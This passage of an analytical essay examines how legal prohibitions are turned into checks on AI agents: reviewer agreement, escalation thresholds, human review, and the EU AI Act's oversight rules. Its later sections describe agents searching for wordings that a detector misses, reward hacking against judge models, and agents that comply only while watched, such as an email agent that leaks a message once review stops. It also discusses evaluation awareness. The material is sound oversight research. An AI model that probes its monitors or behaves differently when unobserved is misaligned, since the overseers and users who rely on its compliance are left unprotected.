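A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions also needs those decisions to be reasonably consistent. In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024) tested a more basic kind of agreement, whether readers agree on which words in a law are open-textured, a term they used broadly to include vague, ambiguous and contested words. Of their 26 participants, 20 were law students who worked in ten pairs on extracts from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and two EU data protection laws.

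The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the students worked alone, the average kappa was 0.24. Each student then saw the words that only their partner had marked and could add them to their own list. The average rose to 0.70, with a median of 0.76.

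Guitton and colleagues take the second figure as evidence that legal readers can agree, but some students may have deferred to their partners. The researchers found that the students' reasons for marking words were distributed similarly in both rounds, which suggests that they weren't accepting words at random. They still might not have reached the same view alone. A company that wants to know how doubtful a case is should probably record its reviewers' separate opinions before they confer.

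The open-textured words that the students marked were also common, appearing in about 66% of the clauses in the four laws. A shorter list from an earlier stage of the study covered about 60%. The researchers had chosen laws in which they expected many such words, so a tax code might have fewer. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, 2025), a follow-up study with twelve annotators, again found low agreement.

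Readers can disagree even about whether a passage contains a prohibition. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), three law students looked for prohibitions in 200 provisions after more than ten rounds of training. Their raw agreement was 95%, but prohibitions were so rare that chance alone would have produced about 90%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.49. One student found 14 prohibitions and another found 8.

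These studies tested how people read laws, not whether they would agree that a particular act broke one. Agreement about acts could be higher, because many acts are plainly lawful. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) trained models to find unstated references to laws in French court decisions, and the models tended to fail on the cases that divided legal experts. If this also holds for conduct, a Blocker trained on lawyers' decisions will still be least reliable on acts that lawyers disagree about. The paper suggests using models to rank cases for human review instead of having them answer yes or no.

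### How many acts to refer

Suppose an agent performs 100,000 acts a day and a lawyer needs five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 8,333 hours a day, or about 1,190 lawyers working seven hours each. If 1% of the acts are doubtful and the agent refers only those, the work falls to about 83 hours a day, or 12 lawyers.

The company can adjust the reviewers' workload by changing how doubtful an act must be before a person sees it. The table assumes that 100 of the 100,000 acts are unlawful and that a classifier ranks the acts by risk. The figures for how many unlawful acts rank near the top are invented.

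| Share of acts referred | Review time per day | Breaches referred | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 17 hours | 50 | 50 |
| 1% | 83 hours | 80 | 20 |
| 5% | 417 hours | 95 | 5 |

At the strictest setting, the company spends about 20 minutes of review on each breach it finds. Going from 1% to 5% finds 15 more breaches, but each takes about 22 hours of review. A company might accept that much review to catch drug advice to vulnerable users, but not to catch a slightly exaggerated slogan.

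DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold for an agent that can estimate its own chance of being right. If review costs c_r and a mistake costs c_m, the agent should refer the decision when that chance is below:

τ = 1 − c_r / c_m

If a review costs £10 and a breach costs £500, the agent should refer any act it is less than 98% sure is lawful. This assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, each referral costs £10 plus an expected £50 for mistakes, and the threshold falls to 88%. By this formula, an agent with a less reliable reviewer should refer fewer acts, though it may be better to refuse the acts it no longer refers or to find a better reviewer. The formula, like a penalty, requires someone to put a price on each breach.

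### Whether agents ask when they should

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight language models hand decisions to a person. The models predicted outcomes such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and the researchers told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was for each case. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. When the models had to rely on their own estimates of accuracy, they were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

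After researchers trained one small model to calculate the expected loss from a mistake before deciding, it made almost no errors, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. When they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure and was right only about 84% of the time. Legal questions that no court has considered have no such figure, so this training may help least with them.

An agent may also ask less often in practice than its answers to test questions suggest. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models scenarios such as cleaning up a downloads folder, where moving a file to the trash is easy to undo but deleting it permanently is not. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of cases when it judged a proposed action, but in only 4.2% when it did the same tasks itself. All ten models asked less often when acting. The reason is unclear, because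 the version in which the models acted also didn't show them a proposed action or mention permission.

People don't fully agree on when an agent should ask, either. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios, and their chance-corrected agreement on whether the agent should go ahead was 0.543. But when a written policy determined the answer, the three models Pochampally tested followed it at least 97% of the time. "Ask when in doubt" is itself a standard, and agents follow rules like "ask before deleting anything permanently" more reliably. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a policy of this kind, under which an agent refers an action to a human if it is unlikely to succeed, can't be undone or exceeds a spending limit. The last two conditions apply even when the agent is confident.

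### Asking a legal adviser

In O'Keefe's procedure from *Law-Following AI 1*, the agent refuses clearly illegal acts and asks a legal adviser, the "Counselor", about doubtful ones. The Counselor predicts how a fair hearing would end if everyone knew all the relevant facts. O'Keefe thinks automating this role, at least partly, would probably work best in the long run.

An agent that benefits from a favourable opinion has a reason to withhold facts, and O'Keefe acknowledges that it might hide what it knows or intends. The sales agent could ask the adviser whether it may tell customers that stock is low, without telling the adviser that the warehouse is full. A company can reduce this risk by giving the adviser direct access to the stock records, but there may be no records of what the agent intends.

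The procedure also leaves the final decision to the agent. A company could turn the adviser into a reviewer by letting the agent act only with the adviser's approval. Even then, the agent would never refer an act it had wrongly classed as clearly legal. Using a separate classifier to select acts for review, or reviewing a random sample of the acts the agent didn't refer, would catch some of these mistakes.

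### Article 14 and over-reliance on machines

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to the AI Act website's *Article 14*.

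Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each act. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has its own exceptions for policing, border control and asylum. For other uses, a company could apparently comply by giving someone the job of monitoring the system and the power to stop it, provided this oversight was effective.

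Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for reducing this bias between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. Awareness may not be enough if the company using the system gives its reviewers too little time.

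The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. This suggests that a review screen with a one-click "approve" button and a long form for blocking would encourage approvals.

Judges seem less susceptible. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend and finds that it has at most a very modest effect on judges' decisions, with no sign that they use it as a shortcut. One study found that the software's influence declined over time. But judges decide cases in their own names and have to answer for the result. The 12 reviewers in the earlier example would each see about 83 referrals a day, and about 92% of those would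 be lawful, so a reviewer who approved everything would usually be right. If the company used the approvals as training labels, its classifier would learn to let through the breaches that reviewer had approved.

A company can measure how often reviewers miss breaches by secretly adding known ones to the queue, with safeguards so that the agent never carries them out. If a reviewer approves ten out of fifty, the reviewer is probably approving roughly a fifth of similar real breaches.

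## What the eight cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, somebody replaced the words of a prohibition with something that a computer or a busy reviewer could apply.

| Case | What resists formalization | Proxy used or proposed | Who chose it | Method | What the proxy misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair selling | Weighing harm against benefit | Estimated chance that a message is unfair | The seller and its lawyers | Penalty, constraint or shield | True facts arranged to mislead |
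| Spoofing | Intent to cancel | Likeness to one scripted spoofer | A researcher | Penalty or filter using a learned detector | Deception that follows another pattern |
| Housing ads | Which audience counts as neutral | Gap between eligible and actual audience | Meta and the US government | Reward for narrowing the gap | Bias in the advertiser's own targeting |
| Price collusion | What a firm would do if undercut | Response to a forced price cut, or regret | Researchers | Audit or penalty | An agreement between the owners |
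| Careful driving | Due care and unlisted exceptions | Distances and logical formulas | Engineers | Shield, with penalties in training | Hazards nobody wrote down |
| Manipulation | What the person would otherwise have decided | Shift in preferences, or a judge's score | Researchers | Penalty, or ignoring reward gained through beliefs | Whether the change was good for the person |
| Standards read by models | The meaning of the words | A model's reading | Whoever picks the model and its instructions | Reward or check before acting | Mistakes that all the models share |
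| Human review | Recognizing a breach in time | A reviewer's decision | The company that employs the reviewer | Approval or labels | Facts the reviewer never sees |

A public authority negotiated the proxy only in the housing case. In the other seven, a company or a group of researchers chose it, usually without asking the people the law protects.

The omissions call for different remedies. An order book doesn't record what a trader intended, and a price list doesn't show how a rival would have responded to a discount. An experimenter with a copy of the software can learn a good deal about both by rerunning the situation. Rerunning it won't settle who ought to see a housing advertisement, or whether a tutor should change a pupil's tastes, because people disagree about what the baseline should be.

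### How an agent finds the errors in a proxy

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) puts it. A simple model shows why this happens to a detector. Suppose the detector misses a fixed share ε of all unlawful sales messages, and the wording determines which ones, so that a message it misses once will get through every time. If an agent tries *n* unlawful wordings, the chance that it finds at least one the detector misses is:

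1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

| Unlawful wordings tried | Detector misses 2.5% | Detector misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 22% | 1% |
| 100 | 92% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

As with the dark-pattern classifier, if an unlawful message that the detector misses sells better than any lawful one, training will settle on that message. The detector still misses only 2.5% of the messages in its original test, but it now misses every message the agent sends. A detector that is 25 times as accurate delays this but does not prevent it.

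The model depends on the errors being repeatable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of language models trained against automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one experiment on arithmetic, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. This supports Byrd's advice to use several detectors, perhaps picking one at random for each message. But the detectors have to make different mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models provide only about two independent votes.

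*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which is wrong by the same amount everywhere still ranks every option correctly. If the detector overstated every risk by ten points, an agent with a penalty would therefore choose the same pitch, but a shield with a fixed threshold would start to block lawful pitches.

### Evidence on optimizing against learned scores

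Recent experiments separate two ways a learned score can fail. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions while a judge model checked each answer against a rubric. At intervals, they had three stronger models check whether the answers deserved to pass the rubric items they had newly passed. The share of new medical passes that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% when the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Williams and colleagues also used to filter their chatbot's training data. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

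But the stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Similarly, a better judge can keep a sales agent from wrongly passing a fairness test, but it can't add a part of the law that the test omits.

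In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning began writing longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates can have the same effect without any training. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a program picked the candidate answer that a learned checker scored highest. The true quality of its pick peaked at about 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048. When the program instead tested candidates by executing them, quality kept rising, to 0.83. Comparing "only two left" with the stock database is a direct check, like executing the candidates.

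Learned scores sometimes work. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model with a rubric distilled from experts, then had two other models judge the answers without the rubric. The paper reports that the improvement held up under both judges.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even the complete training log cannot show whether a checker accepted wrong answers, because it looks just as it would if every accepted answer were right. The paper also shows that auditing some accepted answers can reduce errors and increase correct answers, provided the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward for errors. Those audits reveal the true label, but an open legal question may have no true label until a court rules.

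### Norms as prices

A related argument concerns conduct that nobody scores at all. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, published in September, reason roughly as follows:

1. Training shapes an agent's norms only through conduct that somebody scores.
2. Two policies that behave identically whenever they are scored receive identical scores.
3. Deployed agents do some of their work unscored, and can tell better than chance when this is so.
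4. Good behaviour under scoring therefore can't show that an agent follows a norm elsewhere.

One example is an email agent that must never disclose private messages. One version always complies, while another complies only while somebody reviews its traffic, then leaks a message to rescue a stalled deal once the review stops. Experiments have found that some models behave differently when cues suggest that nobody is checking, and that some learn to hide misconduct instead of stopping it.

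The premise that norms come only from scored conduct is true of rewards, but less obviously true of the rest of a language model's training, which includes a great deal of text. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper from November, concedes that learning from documents attaches no penalty to a violation. It adds that such documents also don't address what the agent does when nobody notices.

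The second premise is close to arithmetic. Tran and Yu's two high-priced pairs of agents illustrate it. Their ordinary price records looked alike, though only one pair would punish a discount. However, equal scores don't make two policies equally likely to emerge from training. The same network produces an agent's conduct in scored and unscored situations, so training on the scored ones also affects conduct in the others. The effect depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some policies rather than others that fit the data equally well. A bias towards simplicity favours the email agent that never leaks, because it doesn't need to work out whether anyone is watching. A bias towards reusing existing abilities favours the agent that leaks only when unwatched, since language models can already recognize many tests. Baum and colleagues took no side on this in September.

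Their November paper argues that inductive bias may not determine which of the two policies the agent learns. If some training tasks can succeed only through a violation that nobody notices, the policies no longer score the same. Suppose that in 2% of a sales agent's training conversations, only an unnoticed lie can make the sale, and each such sale earns a reward of 20. An agent that lies only in those conversations earns 0.4 more per conversation, on average, than one that never lies. The size of this advantage depends on the training tasks, and a developer can reduce it by rewarding the agent for reporting that it can't complete a task lawfully.

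The conclusion is weakest against random audits. Suppose a company records every conversation, and a lawyer later reads 300 chosen at random. The agent can't tell which conversations will be read, so it can't treat them differently. If the lawyer finds no breach, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce no breaches in a sample of 300 less than 5% of the time. Baum and colleagues accept that random audits make it harder for an agent to tell when it is safe to break a norm, but reply that a large enough gain could still outweigh the risk. Random audits have a more basic limit when the prohibition is vague, because the lawyer counts only breaches that are recognizable from a transcript.

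### Teaching the reasons and looking inside

Developers can also tell a model what its norms are and why it should follow them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one set citing affordability and the other American values. Both copies then trained on identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These examples fit either explanation, so the documents determined how each copy generalised. The copy given the affordability documents came to favour cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American political positions.

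The researchers also compared two ways of expanding a short list of rules, which is directly relevant to how to give an agent a statute. One model reinterpreted its own rules to justify harm in 20% of cases with the short list, 12% when the list included more detailed subrules, and 2% when it explained the reasons for the rules instead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in research at Anthropic. Examples of a model declining to misbehave reduced misconduct in similar tests from 22% to 15%, while examples that also discussed the model's ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.

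Baum and colleagues reply that written principles are only an input, and that how the agent's conduct is scored still determines what it does with them. The results above suggest that this understates how much such texts can shape behaviour in new situations. But because those results come from tests, they can't show that agents follow the principles when nobody is checking. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on scenarios like those in a test improved results on that test but not on their wider audit.

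Inspecting a model's internal activity might supply the missing evidence, but the instruments for doing so are hard to validate because researchers usually check them against labels based on observed behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a purpose-built model in which a known marker shows whether the model classifies its situation as a test, so researchers can check whether their instruments give the right answer. Baum and colleagues object that an instrument that works on such a model may fail on an ordinary one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also relays a caution that these readings may respond to the format of a prompt.

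The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what developers can prove than as a prediction of what agents will do. An agent may well follow a norm when unobserved, and good training probably makes this more likely, but test results alone don't prove that it will.

### Prices and sanctions

Even if every violation were detected, an agent that weighs a penalty for breaking a norm against its reward would still break the norm for a large enough gain. The sales agent went back to lying when demand rose. One alternative is Neufeld's method, which ranks compliance above reward. Baum and colleagues grant that a strict ranking stops profit from outweighing the norm, but the ranking still counts only the violations that somebody noticed.

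Heavier penalties can also make agents worse at their task. *NormGym* (2026) reports training two simple agents in a game with an unstated norm. They completed the task in 100% and 98% of episodes without penalties, but in only 11% and 16% with them. The share of episodes in which they completed the task while obeying the norm rose only slightly, from 7% to 8% for one agent and from 9% to 13% for the other. The penalties covered collisions as well as norm violations, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them caused the drop in completion.

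The legal scholar Robert Cooter examined the difference between a price and a punishment in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a digest of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, a price is what someone pays to do what is permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing what is forbidden. A sanction makes a person's costs jump at the legal line, so people respond more to where the line is than to moderate changes in the penalty. With a price, they respond to the amount. Cooter recommends sanctions when officials know how people should behave but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know the best level of the activity.

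On this test, a fixed line suits following distance, because a regulator can choose a reasonable gap without knowing how much harm one tailgating car does. A price could suit small delays and minor risks across a fleet, because these are easier to measure than the ideal amount of caution. For manipulation, regulators have neither a good measure of harm nor an agreed level of acceptable influence.

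A person can still weigh a sanction in Cooter's sense against the gain from breaking the law, so Baum and colleagues would class it as a price. They want a norm to exclude that gain as a reason. Many people seem to treat some laws this way. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, writes that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance, and doubts that they are even the typical reason.

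### Making violations unavailable

When no gain should override a norm, Baum and colleagues recommend removing the forbidden act from the agent's options. For example, an agent without access to a file can't read it, however much it would gain. Ordinary software enforces the restriction in the same way whether or not the agent thinks anyone is watching, so testing that software is more informative than testing the agent.

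In some of the eight cases, designers can remove the agent's means of breaking the rule. Byrd's restricted trader couldn't leave bids waiting, so it couldn't spoof. A rent program that never receives competitors' private data can't use it. This approach is also promising for procedural duties. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts data protection law and security standards into small rules that a program can check against a log of everything an agent did. Where a rule requires authorization before an agent opens a record, the system could keep the record locked until the agent is authorized.

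Manipulation has no such lock, because software can block a manipulative message only after something recognizes it, and classifiers, judge models and reviewers all make errors. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open-textured norms, including those on some forms of manipulation, to trained dispositions and continuing oversight. Their remedy therefore works best for prohibitions that were already fairly precise.

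The cases give two reasons to prefer a separate guard, even one that relies on a learned component. Developers can test it directly, and it can refuse an act or refer it for review when its confidence is low. But if the guard is active during training, the agent can learn which wordings get past it, much as a sales agent can drift towards the highest risk its shield allows. Using a different guard after release would help, unless both guards miss the same violations.

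A developer could also block more behavior than the law forbids. Barring a chatbot from discussing medicines prevents dangerous advice about them without anyone having to define it, but also stops the chatbot from reminding a patient to take a prescription.

### Criteria for choosing a method

How readily a system should block an act depends on the cost of a mistake in either direction. If *p* is the probability that the act is unlawful, c_b the cost of blocking a lawful act and c_m the cost of missing an unlawful one, blocking is the cheaper choice when:

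*p* > c_b / (c_b + c_m)

For an exaggerated slogan, a wrong block might cost £10 in lost profit and a missed breach £30, so the shop should block the slogan when the probability of a breach exceeds 25%. For advice about drugs, a wrong block might cost the user £10 in inconvenience and a missed breach £10,000. The threshold is then about 0.1%, which would block many harmless answers, so it would be better to pass doubtful ones to a person.

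The formula assumes that blocking is safe, which isn't always true. A shop can replace a doubtful sales pitch with a plain one, but a car that stops in a motorway lane because every option looks unlawful creates a new danger. The cases also differ in how reversible the harm is. If a landlord's advertisement reaches too few people today, it can reach more tomorrow, so periodic correction may be enough, but it can't undo harmful advice that a user has already acted on.

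| Method | Delay before acting | When the law changes | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | None | Retrain the agent | Frequent, small harms that somebody can measure |
| Constraint | None | Retrain the agent | Limits that the law itself states as a rate |
| Shield with an exact rule | Very short | Edit the rule | Acts that a program can check against records |
| Shield with a classifier | Short | Relabel examples and retrain the classifier | Fast decisions with recognizable patterns |
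| Judge model | Often seconds | Change its instructions | Varied conduct with little time pressure |
| Human approval | Minutes or longer | Brief the reviewers | Rare acts with serious or permanent effects |

These criteria can conflict. Spoofing is serious enough to justify human approval, but trading is too fast for it. Disparate impact in housing seems to suit a trained constraint because the settlement stated its targets as rates, but federal policy on disparate impact changed within a few years, which favours a method that a developer can edit without retraining.

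### Whether vagueness is worth keeping

Replacing a vague prohibition with an exact one may remove a useful reason for caution. One defence of vagueness is that people who don't know where the line is stay well away from it instead of going right up to it.

Suppose the law forbids "aggressive" reminders, and a court is equally likely to decide that the first unlawful reminder in a week is the fifth, sixth, seventh or eighth. Each reminder up to the eighth earns a shop 10, and breaking the law costs 100. The fifth through eighth reminders each add 10 in revenue and 25 in expected penalties, so the shop stops at four. If it knew the seventh was the first unlawful reminder, it would send six.

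With a penalty of 30, the result reverses. Each extra reminder now adds only 7.5 in expected penalties, so the shop sends all eight. If it had known that the line was at the seventh, it would have stopped at six, because six reminders earn 60 and eight earn only 50 after the penalty. Vagueness replaces the sudden jump in Cooter's sanction with a gradual increase, which works much like a price and deters conduct near the line only if the penalty is large enough.

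Vagueness also deters lawful conduct, and it can leave people unsure whether they have done enough. The issue of *Regulation* that summarizes Cooter's article also summarizes a 1984 article by Michael Greve on school desegregation. In 1970 a judge ordered Pasadena, California, to ensure that no school had a majority of students from any minority group, and the school board complied. When families later moved and a few schools no longer met the standard, the judge ordered new reassignments, but the Supreme Court overruled the order. Greve remarks that a judge who sets too clear a standard "runs the risk that they will meet it". A court that wanted continuing efforts might therefore prefer a vague standard, though a school board might reply that it is entitled to know when it has complied.

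A developer can reproduce the effect of the heavy penalty with a safety margin, by limiting the agent to four reminders. Like the penalty, this keeps the agent away from the legal limit but also rules out the same lawful reminders. However, the margin applies only to the number of reminders. If longer messages or messages sent at midnight sell better, training will push the agent towards those. A marketing manager who was unsure what "aggressive" meant would probably avoid midnight messages as well. To give the agent the same general caution, the developer would need a score that rises with every kind of pressure a court might object to. Writing that score requires a definition of "aggressive", which the law does not provide.
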